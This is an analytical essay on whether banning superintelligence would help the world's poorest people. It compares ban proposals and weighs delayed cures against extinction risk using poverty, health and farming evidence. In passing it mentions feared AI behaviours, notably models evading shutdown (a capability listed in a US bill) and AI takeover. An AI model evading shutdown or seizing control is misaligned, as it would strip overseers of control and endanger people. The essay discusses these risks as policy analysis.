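# Whether banning superintelligence serves the interests of the global poor

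## Settle which ban is being judged, and for whom

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, persuasion, planning and designing new AI. It does not yet exist by the definitions in current ban proposals, though several companies are trying to build it. Its supporters expect faster cures and much faster economic growth. Others fear it because they think nobody would be able to control it, and some of them expect it to kill everyone.

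Since 2025, campaigners and legislators have proposed making it illegal to develop superintelligence. A ban is a legal prohibition on developing it, either permanent or lasting until stated conditions are met. A prohibition with an end date or a fixed review date is a moratorium. Permitted AI is the AI that people may still build and use under a given ban. Whether a ban would be good or bad for the world's poorest people depends a good deal on the specific proposal and on what would happen without it.

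### The proposals

The broadest appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Its backers include Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen, as Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, notes in an essay for Persuasion. The Statement is a petition and has no legal force. It doesn't specify which countries' publics must agree. If the buy-in of American voters alone were enough, the global poor would have no say in when the prohibition ended.

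In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, propose a treaty that would outlaw research into more powerful AI techniques. It would also place all large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. As a last resort, signatories would enforce the treaty with military strikes on data centres. No government has taken up the treaty in that form.

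In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says that ControlAI wrote the bill and that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government declined, and Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Ministers left room for narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Late in the year, Burnham instead worked on a plan for international safeguards that did not include a ban.

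ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, shows how far such a law could reach, though it may differ in places from the text before Parliament. It would criminalise building superintelligence, automating AI research, and recklessly making AI materially better at certain "precursor" skills, such as hacking or designing dangerous technologies. Individuals could face life imprisonment. A developer charged with intentional development could not use intended benefits of any kind as a defence. Developers would also have to manage harmless abilities that might carry over into the precursor skills, so a model for designing medicines could come under the rules if the same knowledge helped to design pathogens. However, the minister would have to show that the precautions go no further than the threats require.

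The draft applies only to activities that take place in substantial part in the United Kingdom. So long as companies elsewhere carried on, it would do little on its own to deny a farmer in Malawi the benefits of superintelligence or protect her from its risks. Its larger effect would come from requiring the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, including measures to induce other countries to join.

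The American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines two measures that people often confuse: a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on "advanced" AI. The House bill defines advanced AI as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Leading models passed that threshold some years ago. Nobody could train, modify or newly release such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. After that, new advanced models would need federal approval, as Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The pause would affect poor people sooner than the ban, because it would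 hold back systems that already exist or nearly exist.

The Act's prospects have changed since October, when Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that the Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, called for the ban the next day. The bills were still in committee, and Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump still opposes rules of this kind, so a new majority alone does not make the Act law.

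ControlAI has also shared a draft with congressional offices. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes the draft as prohibiting superintelligence while letting other AI development continue for defence and competitiveness. It does not include a pause like the one Sanders and Casar propose.

| Proposal | What it prohibits | What AI stays legal | How long it lasts | Who enforces it |
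|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Other AI, by implication | Until scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named |
| Yudkowsky and Soares treaty | Research and training towards more powerful AI; large unmonitored chip clusters | Existing AI on monitored chips | No fixed date | Signatory states, by force if necessary |
| Sobel's UK bill (ControlAI's draft) | Superintelligence; automated AI research; reckless improvement of listed dangerous skills | Other AI, if developers take set precautions | No end date | Home Secretary and courts, for UK activities |
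| Sanders and Casar Act | Superintelligence and certain dangerous capabilities; temporarily, training or modifying advanced AI | Smaller and already released models without those capabilities; later, approved advanced models | Ban permanent; pause until a department and rules exist | New federal department and courts |
| ControlAI's US draft | Developing superintelligence | Other AI, including for defence | No end date given | US government, with allies deterring other states |

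A local attempt shows how hard a ban can be to enforce. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed a superintelligence ban by seven votes to none. The mayor announced in November that she would veto it because she could not see how the city would identify violations without monitoring private digital activity, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026). The ordinance's author conceded that the city could not enforce it. National governments have better tools. Miotti argues in Persuasion that they could monitor the few companies that make advanced chips and the data centres that use them, though he expects better algorithms and hardware to make this harder, perhaps within a few years.

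### Where the line falls

The proposals define superintelligence differently, and the definition determines which AI systems the poor could still use. The Statement concerns systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their American bill, sets a lower bar. It covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording might cover a system that is only as good as a competent nurse, agronomist and teacher. Press accounts of the bill describe AI that exceeds or surpasses humans, which would leave such a system legal. Whether the Act would ban it may therefore depend on which wording survives.

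Under ControlAI's British draft, the test is whether an AI system could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police, not how its intelligence compares with that of humans. A very capable medical research system could therefore stay legal, provided it could not do this and its makers had not broken the rules on precursors.

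The American bill also covers certain dangerous abilities short of superintelligence. HK01's Chinese-language report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists evading shutdown, unauthorised cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and self-improvement. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that existing chatbots would not automatically become illegal, but a model with one of those abilities might have to lose it. People often mistakenly count every benefit of AI as lost under a ban, but it is also wrong to assume that a law with "superintelligence" in its title affects nothing else.

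### Who the global poor are

The global poor are people in any country who live below or near the World Bank's international poverty line. The definition includes people near the line because one illness or failed harvest could push many of them below it. Since June 2025 the line has been $3.00 per person per day in 2021 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living, so it represents roughly what $3.00 would have bought in the United States in 2021. When the Bank adopted this line, it estimated that about 808 million people, or one in ten, would fall below it in 2025. The earlier line was $2.15 in 2017 prices. The June 2025 revision raised the Bank's estimate for 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, because the higher line added more than 200 million people and new survey data from India offset only part of that increase. Comparing counts based on different lines can therefore make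 poverty seem to have jumped when only the measure changed.

Around two-thirds of those below the line live in sub-Saharan Africa. Most of the others live in South Asia or in countries at war or recovering from it, and India alone still has tens of millions. Roughly half of the total are children under 18, about 412 million in 2024 according to the World Bank and UNICEF. Their age matters to the judgement because a child of eight, if she survives the wait, can wait longer for a late benefit than a woman of sixty can. The child also has more years to lose in an AI catastrophe, meaning that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of control, or a disaster that kills millions.

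The interests of these people are not the same as those of the governments of poorer states. A finance ministry may want a data centre for the tax revenue while the villages nearby get neither the money nor the electricity. An army may welcome a ban because it fears a neighbour's weapons, even if the ban delays a treatment that the country's poorest patients need. Governments can also represent their poor quite faithfully, and the two probably have similar interests in safety from catastrophe. But a minister's vote on a treaty is evidence of what that government wants, and only indirect evidence of what would help a landless labourer.

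### What a ban would replace

Whether a ban is better depends on the alternative, and people who argue about it often have different alternatives in mind. One is an unrestricted race, in which companies and states build more capable AI as fast as they can. American policy is closer to this than to a ban. The Standard reports that an executive order rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, though it includes some national security measures. Britain has not chosen a ban either. The minister for AI told Parliament the day before Sobel introduced his bill that Britain should develop and benefit from "the most advanced AI", but warned that control had to keep up (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

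The other alternative is pacing, under which superintelligence still arrives, but later and, its supporters hope, more safely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation that include audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

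Governments could make pacing compulsory. A House of Commons committee has proposed a regulator that could pause high-risk training and prohibit unsafe releases, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports. Burnham hopes G20 leaders will agree in November 2027 to his "Manchester Compact", a plan for human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

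Miotti rejects pacing because he thinks slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction. He sees no method of controlling superintelligence in sight, so he thinks extra years would only postpone the same risk. Supporters of pacing think the extra years would lead to better methods. Nobody has shown who is right, and the verdict on a ban can depend on the answer.

The following calculation, whose inputs are all invented, illustrates this dependence. Take a poor person aged 20 with 50 years left, and count each year under permitted AI and ordinary progress as 1. Suppose that superintelligence, if it goes well, makes each later year worth 1.3 to her on average, after allowing for the chance that its benefits never reach her. Suppose also that she loses all her remaining years if its arrival causes a catastrophe. If it arrives after T years with a chance p of catastrophe, the expected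 value of her remaining years is T + (1 − p) × (50 − T) × 1.3.

| Course | Arrival (years) | Chance of catastrophe | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5 | 20% | 51.8 |
| Pacing that lowers the risk | 10 | 8% | 57.8 |
| Pacing that leaves the risk unchanged | 10 | 20% | 51.6 |
| Ban, lifted when safety improves | 25 | 3% | 56.5 |
| Ban that someone evades | 15 | 20% | 51.4 |
| Ban never lifted | Never | None | 50.0 |

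On these numbers, a ban that lifts after 25 years does much better than the race. It does worse than pacing if pacing lowers the risk as much as its supporters hope, but better if Miotti is right about pacing. The permanent ban comes last, but if the chance of catastrophe in a race were 25 per cent instead of 20, the race would fall to 48.9 and even the permanent ban would do better. An evaded ban does slightly worse than the race, because she waits ten more years and faces the same danger at the end. A fair comparison therefore gives every option a realistic chance of failing. Assuming a perfectly enforced ban and a reckless race, or an easily evaded ban and a safe arrival of superintelligence, decides the result in advance.

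To replace the invented numbers, we need to work out, in order, what a ban would withhold and when the poor would otherwise have had it, how many people would die during the delay, how much risk a poor person has reason to accept, and how much extra weight the worst-off should receive. We then need to consider how a ban would affect poor people's safety in a catastrophe, the export jobs that poorer countries rely on, who receives the income from advanced AI, and the bargaining power of poorer states. We can check the result against what those countries and their citizens ask for. After that, we can compare the main kinds of ban and reach a verdict.

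## Work out what the ban withholds and when the poor would have had it

A ban would deprive a poor person of whatever superintelligence would have brought her beyond what permitted AI and ordinary progress bring. If a chatbot the ban permits can already teach her daughter mathematics, the ban does not take those lessons away. The main published estimates of what AI will do for poor countries concern ordinary AI, so anyone who quotes one of them as the loss from a ban on superintelligence is counting gains the ban would leave in place.

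How much a poor person loses from a ban also depends on whether and when she would have received the benefits. Reach is the probability that a benefit created by superintelligence ever gets to a given poor person. Diffusion lag is the time between a technology's first use in rich countries and its wide use in poor ones. If this lag means that a cure would have arrived after a woman in rural Niger had died, she loses nothing when a ban prevents it.

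### What permitted AI already does

Some of the best results so far come from schools. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) offered randomly chosen secondary pupils six weeks of tutoring with a chatbot. *Unlocking the Potential*, an International Monetary Fund paper on sub-Saharan Africa (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), puts the improvement at roughly two years of schooling. Measuring it in years makes the gain look larger, because pupils in many poor countries learn little in an ordinary school year. A moderate rise in test scores, here about 0.3 standard deviations, can therefore equal years of schooling. A test at the end of a short course also can't show how much the pupils will remember.

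Rori, a mathematics tutor used in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about five dollars each, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

The evidence from Kenyan clinics is more mixed. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Schindler and colleagues note that in an early study of nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Researchers then ran a randomised trial to see whether patients also did better, assigning 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 without it, according to ReachMD, a medical education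 service. Among the 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Hospitalisations and deaths were also similar, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. However, the clinicians with the tool wrote fuller notes and better treatment plans.

Treatment in these clinics may have failed for reasons other than poor advice, or the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. When only 2 per cent of treatments fail, researchers need about 11,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 1.5 per cent, and this trial had fewer than 5,000. So it neither establishes a benefit to patients nor rules out a useful one. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI released that model years ago, so the proposals described earlier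 would probably leave it legal.

In a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who could use a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children, the World Bank reports. In a study that Schindler and colleagues cite, farmers who received AI advice by text message had crop yields 16.6 per cent higher and farm incomes 23 per cent higher than a comparison group. That group was matched rather than randomly assigned, so the farmers who chose to use the service may have been more enterprising to begin with. Randomised trials of digital farm advice in five African countries found yield gains of up to 15 per cent, rising to 20–30 per cent where farmers also got complementary inputs.

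There is less evidence that AI improves health care than the number of pilot projects suggests. By the World Bank's count, only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

The World Bank nevertheless thinks AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions (*AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*, 2026). This claim is about spreading existing expertise through tools that are already on sale or that local developers can build from existing models, not about superintelligence. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, said that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Bank Calls on Developing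 Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*, 2026).

The IMF's figure of about 4 per cent for sub-Saharan Africa also concerns ordinary AI, and it comes with conditions that people tend to drop when they quote it. Schindler and colleagues take each sector of the economy and multiply three things: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of firms or workers who adopt it, and the saving on each task. They weight the results by the size of each sector and add them up to get the gain in productivity. To get from there to GDP, they allow for the extra investment that higher productivity attracts:

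GDP gain ≈ productivity gain ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

Under present conditions, this gives a productivity gain of 0.2 per cent and a GDP gain of 0.4 per cent over ten years. The gain is small because about four-fifths of jobs in the region involve little that current AI can do, and fewer than one worker in ten uses it. The higher estimate adds 0.3 points for use in more sectors, 0.8 for faster adoption and 0.8 for better farming. Productivity then rises by 2.1 per cent and GDP by 4.0 per cent. The IMF team calls this a scenario that depends on policy, not a forecast. (Three of its members give 0.2 per cent as the GDP gain under present conditions in IPS's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), but in the paper itself that is the productivity figure.)

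For someone living on $3.00 a day, a proportional share would be 12 cents a day at the end of the decade under the higher estimate and about one cent under the lower. Neither amount should be counted as a loss from a ban that leaves ordinary AI alone.

Some bans would also restrict ordinary AI, and those losses count. The World Bank expects the biggest benefits to come from adapting AI to local languages, laws and needs. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill might stop an American company from adapting a large model to Hausa. It would not cover smaller models, though, and many of the tools in these trials don't need large ones. A ban might also slow the fall in the price of ordinary AI if investors funding data centres in the hope of superintelligence pulled out. Nobody knows how large that effect would be.

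### What seems to need superintelligence

Other promised benefits go well beyond tutoring and clinical advice. The table sorts the main ones by what would remain of them under a ban that permits ordinary AI.

| Promised benefit | What permitted AI offers | What a ban might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring and school support | Gains in several trials | Better tutors, probably a modest addition |
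| Advice for clinicians and farmers | Fewer clinical errors; higher yields in some trials | Expertise beyond that of the best human specialists |
| New drugs, vaccines and crops | Faster screening, design and breeding | Decades of discovery within a few years |
| Cheap robotic construction | Limited automation | Roads, clinics and power lines at a fraction of today's cost |
| Reversal of ageing | Help with research | Many more years of healthy life, if it is possible at all |

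Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, written two years before he called for a slower pace, is the best-known case for the largest gains. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and companies could run millions of copies of it at once. It would do all of a biologist's work, including proposing experiments, directing laboratory work and inventing new methods. Amodei argued that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that such discoveries might come ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. He expected this to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers, and perhaps double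 the human lifespan.

Much of this is conjecture. The tenfold rate is Amodei's judgement, and nobody has had the kind of system he describes to test it with. His estimate allows for the time that cell growth and clinical trials take, but that allowance is also a judgement. The World Bank raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, noting that a company that uses AI to discover medicines may lack the capacity to test them in people. No treatment has yet reversed ageing in humans, so it is even less certain when one will arrive. Amodei is also less confident about poverty than about medicine, because economies depend on people and institutions as well as inventions. He describes annual growth of 20 per cent in poor countries as a dream scenario.

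A ban might not withhold all of Amodei's compressed century. The system he describes beats experts in most relevant fields. The Statement on Superintelligence could still allow a system that was brilliant at biology and mediocre at much else, but the lower threshold in the Sanders and Casar summary would probably prohibit the system Amodei describes. A ban might therefore withhold most of the compressed century under the summary's wording, but only part of it under the Statement's.

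Researchers can also use permitted AI to look for some of the same cures. Neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12 per cent of the global disease burden but receive less than 1 per cent of research spending, according to *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Existing software that predicts protein shapes and screens compounds could shorten the search for vaccines and treatments. Rethink Priorities expects companies to keep using AI on diseases with paying customers unless governments or donors give them a reason not to. Companies would have the same incentive with superintelligence, though it might make research cheap enough for a charity to fund.

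### Whether the gains arrive, and when

The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach poor countries, electricity 40, and computers and the internet 20. AI is spreading faster. Six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic.

Much of that traffic probably came from people who are not poor. By April 2025 nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, against 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. The shares of whole populations are smaller, because not everyone uses the internet. Use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also rises with income. Singapore's use is 4.6 times what would be expected from its population, India's is 0.27 times and Nigeria's is 0.2 times, according to Deena Mousa in the newsletter Under Development.

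Medicines are a closer comparison for the cures that superintelligence might bring. In 1996 doctors in rich countries began using effective combinations of HIV drugs, which cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350 a year, and large donor programmes followed over the next few years. Even so, treatment didn't reach half of the people with HIV in eastern and southern Africa, the region with the most cases, until around 2015. That was nearly 20 years after rich countries began using the drugs, even though any clinic could store the pills on a shelf.

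COVID-19 vaccines reached poor countries faster. Scientists designed the first ones within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. Less than three months later, in February 2021, the international scheme COVAX made its first delivery, to Ghana. But by the end of that year fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in high-income countries. A year later the share in low-income countries was still only about a quarter. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and when more doses came, weak delivery systems and low demand held vaccination back. Designing the vaccines faster would have changed little, because design took hardly any time.

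Mousa argues that AI will do less for poor countries than mobile phones did, because they lack the things that make it useful. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. About 13 per cent of the region's population have no mobile broadband coverage, and another 60 per cent have coverage but don't use it. For the poorest fifth, a basic device that can go online costs about 99 per cent of a month's income.

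Data are another obstacle. A model for detecting tuberculosis that had passed tests elsewhere flagged only about 25 per cent of abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study. A skin-disease app included the right diagnosis in its top five for 17 per cent of dark-skinned patients in Uganda. Its developers had reported accuracy of about 70 per cent on their own data, which came largely from people with light skin. The poorest people may leave too little data for AI to find them. In Bangladesh, researchers used phone records to try to identify the poorest 21 per cent of households for cash payments. The World Bank reports that this method missed an estimated 68 per cent of them, while an ordinary survey of household possessions missed 48 per cent.

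Even if the device works and the diagnosis is right, the patient still needs treatment. Five-year survival with breast cancer is around 90 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in South Africa, and Mousa doubts that earlier detection by AI would do much to close the gap where chemotherapy drugs and radiotherapy machines are scarce. A midwife with an AI-guided ultrasound scanner can spot a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother must then reach a hospital that has a surgeon, blood for transfusions and electricity.

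Mousa's point about delivery applies more strongly to new cures than to some AI tools. A drug or an operation has to reach the patient physically, whereas Rori needs neither a smartphone nor a fast connection, and other small models run offline on a phone.

According to Rethink Priorities, AI does well against information problems, such as missing knowledge, a lack of early warning or a shortage of people who can diagnose disease, but its effect is much less clear where the obstacle is infrastructure, the ability to carry out a plan, or the politics of who gets what. In health, a new test still needs trained workers and a supply chain. In farming, weather forecasts by text message have raised yields by up to 66 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, but farmers often avoid new methods because they distrust the advice or cannot afford a failure. Others follow the advice but have no credit to buy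 fertiliser or no market for a larger harvest. Mousa cites a review of trials in which advice often improved farmers' knowledge but did not consistently raise their profits.

The organisation adds that AI could relieve real suffering without putting poor countries on a path to catching up with rich ones. Its example is M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money service, which reduced poverty but had little detectable effect on national productivity. M-Pesa lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty, or about 2 per cent of Kenyan households. That reduction counts in full when judging what is good for poor people. If superintelligence did something similar for a billion people, a ban would withhold a large gain even if measured growth did not change.

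### Whether superintelligence would supply what is missing

Optimists reply that nearly all the obstacles Mousa describes exist because skilled work is scarce and building is expensive, and that superintelligence might change both. It could design cheaper solar panels, run clinics without doctors, and direct robots that put up power lines. Rethink Priorities' essay does not focus on superintelligence, so its conclusions apply only where more intelligence would not remove the obstacle.

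Mousa answers a milder version of the reply, in which AI becomes so useful that money flows into the electricity and networks it needs. She points out that electricity has been useful for 140 years, yet hundreds of millions of Africans still don't have it. Investors also have little reason to fix one shortage when several others would remain. Recent progress supports her scepticism. About 35 million more people gain access to electricity each year, but population growth reduces the net gain to only 5 million, according to Schindler and colleagues. At that pace, sub-Saharan Africa would need more than a century to connect the roughly 570 million people there who lack power.

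But her precedent is weaker against superintelligence than against ordinary AI. Poor villages have gone without power lines largely because the lines cost more than the villagers can pay, and the optimists expect superintelligence to bring costs down. Cheaper technology has widened access in a similar way before. In much of sub-Saharan Africa fewer than one adult in fifty had a landline, yet mobile networks, which are cheaper to build, reached about half of the region's adults within two decades. Small solar systems that need no grid provided 55 per cent of the region's new electricity connections between 2020 and 2022.

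There is also some evidence that AI can help pay for power. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced plans for a billion-dollar data centre in Kenya that would run on geothermal energy. A large, steady customer can make a new power station worth building, and nearby communities may get electricity as well. But the data centre may instead take power that others would have used. Schindler and colleagues think the outcome depends on the terms of the power contracts and on whether governments require companies to extend the grid, so villages could get no electricity even if the engineering goes well.

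Cheap robots would run into the same difficulty. Somebody must pay for them, choose where they work and settle who owns the land they build on. A government that withholds medicine from a province because it votes for the opposition is unlikely to send robots to treat people there. A superintelligence could give good advice about corruption, but a corrupt minister could ignore it. Much would also depend on who owned the technology and whether they wanted to spend its proceeds on the poor.

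The reply therefore works best for power, roads and equipment, where cost is the main obstacle, and poorly where those in charge have no reason to serve poor people. Even for power and roads, it relies on cheap robotic construction, one of the more speculative promises. Mobile networks were cheap and profitable, but still took two decades to reach half of the region's adults. Someone convinced by the reply should assume a higher reach and a shorter lag, but has no good reason to set the lag at zero.

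### A calculation for the forgone gain

Many benefits of superintelligence would eventually come without it, and for these the loss is the delay. The poor person aged 20 from the earlier calculation has 50 years left. If superintelligence leads to an excellent malaria vaccine in year 7, and the vaccine takes ten more years to come into wide use in her country, she could have it in year 17. If researchers under a ban use permitted AI to find an equally good vaccine in year 20, and it takes the same ten years to reach her, she could have it in year 30. The ban would then withhold 13 years of protection. If her chance of ever getting the vaccine is 60 per cent in either case, the expected loss is 7.8 years of protection.

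The ban withholds the vaccine from her only until she would have had it anyway, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to count all 33 years from year 17 to the end of her life. If the lag before a vaccine reaches her is the same with or without the ban, it doesn't change the length of the delay, provided that she survives the wait. If lags continue to shrink, as they have since the steam engine, the later vaccine will spread faster and the ban will delay her getting it by less than 13 years.

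For benefits that ordinary progress would not bring in her lifetime, the lag matters much more, because it uses up years in which she could have enjoyed them. The earlier calculation put each year after superintelligence arrives at 1.3 on average, against 1 without it. The following formula breaks that number into parts:

Average value of a year = 1 + reach × gain × (years left − lag) ÷ years left

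Here "years left" means the number of years she lives after superintelligence arrives, which is 45 if it arrives in year 5. The gain is what the benefits add to the value of a year of her life once she has them. Suppose it is 0.9, which nearly doubles the value of the year. This number is invented, and the optimists would choose a larger one. The table gives the average value of a year for different lags and degrees of reach.

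| Diffusion lag | Reach 30% | Reach 60% | Reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.63 |
| 20 years, as for the internet | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| 40 years, as for electricity | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.09 |

The 1.3 in the earlier calculation corresponds to a lag of 20 years and a reach of 60 per cent. Younger people do somewhat better because they have more years left after the lag. For a child of eight with 62 years to live, the same assumptions give 1.35.

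These differences can change whether a race to superintelligence or a permanent ban is better for her. If the race carries a chance p of a catastrophe that kills her when superintelligence arrives, it is better for her than the ban only when the average value of a year exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − p). At the 20 per cent chance used earlier, the threshold is 1.25. To pass it, reach must be above about 36 per cent with a lag of 10 years, and above 50 per cent with a lag of 20 years. With electricity's lag of 40 years, even 90 per cent reach would not be enough unless the gain were above 2.5, meaning that each year with the benefits was worth more than three and a half ordinary years.

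## Count the deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would have saved some of them, a ban that postpones it leads to deaths, many of them among poor people. This argument works only if superintelligence could prevent a good share of deaths, its cures would reach the people who would otherwise die, the ban would postpone those cures, and nothing else would save the same people in the meantime. The lives lost to the delay must also outnumber the lives that the ban can be expected to save by making an AI catastrophe less likely.

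### From Bostrom to Barnett

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the best-known paper on what delay forfeits, estimates how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. Even counting only ordinary biological humans, each second of delay in settling it would forfeit more than ten trillion possible lives. The paper nevertheless concludes that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed.

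Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, concluded that a utilitarian who counts future people should put safety far ahead of speed, despite this apparent case for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last for years or decades. If the future could run for a billion years, raising the probability that it happens at all by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it.

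Bostrom was much less sure what followed from the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. Extinction would have taken about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this loss was in the same range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it was very important but did not completely outweigh other concerns. If technology might enormously extend the lives of some people now alive, speed would also matter, because they would have to survive until it arrived. He left open how to balance speed against preventing extinction.

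In 2025, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, argued for developing AI quickly for the sake of people alive today. He refuses to let the interests of possible future people outweigh those of the billions now alive. He also denies that an AI takeover would destroy the long-term future as an asteroid strike would, because AI systems might continue a valuable civilisation without humans. Such a civilisation would not help a family in Malawi, and Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for those alive at the time. He acknowledges that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

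Barnett wrote that a pause could contribute to the early deaths of around a billion people if it set medicine back by a decade. That estimate is too high, because at 62 million deaths a year, 620 million people die in a decade. In a more careful calculation, Barnett allowed for the expected rise in deaths and used an average of 68 million a year, which gives 680 million, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population. Even this total includes people who die in road accidents or at the age of 95. A delay would cause that many early deaths only if the new medicine would have saved everyone, everywhere, from the first day.

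Barnett compared the 8.3 per cent with the benefit of a ten-year pause that halves a 2 per cent risk of extinction. That pause would reduce the risk by only 1 percentage point, so the comparison came out strongly against it. If the pause halved a 20 per cent risk, the reduction would be 10 points, more than the 8.3, and the same method would favour the pause.

### The break-even sum

Let d be the share of the population that dies in a year, and s the share of those deaths that superintelligence would avert. Postponing superintelligence by a year then costs s × d of the population. Extinction kills everyone, so cutting its probability by one percentage point saves 1 per cent of the population on average. A year's delay pays in lives if:

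Cut in extinction risk > s × d

In 2024 about 62 million people died out of 8.2 billion. The death rate that year was 7.64 per thousand, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate*, so d is about 0.76 per cent. If superintelligence would avert every death, a year's delay has to cut the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points to break even. If it would avert a quarter of them, the bar is 0.19 points, which means bringing a 10 per cent risk down to 9.81 per cent. A ten-year delay needs ten times as much, or 1.9 points. (Strictly, superintelligence saves these lives only if it doesn't cause a catastrophe first. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, the bar is a fifth lower.)

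The deaths during a delay should be weighed only against the extinction risk that the delay removes, though people sometimes weigh them against the whole risk. If the risk is 20 per cent with or without the ban, the ban saves nobody from extinction.

The result is similar for poor countries. INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations projections from the French demographic institute, puts Africa's death rate in 2026 at 7.5 per thousand, or 11.9 million deaths a year in a population of 1.585 billion. In 2024 the Population Reference Bureau, an American research group, published national rates in *Deaths per 1,000 Population*. Of the 26 countries on the World Bank's low-income list for its 2024 fiscal year, 25 had rates between 5 and 11, and the median was 7.5. The exception was the Central African Republic, at 20.

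| Population | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Bar if superintelligence averts every death | Bar if it averts a quarter | Bar if it averts a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 7.6 | 0.76 points | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Africa | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Uganda | 5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| DR Congo | 9 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
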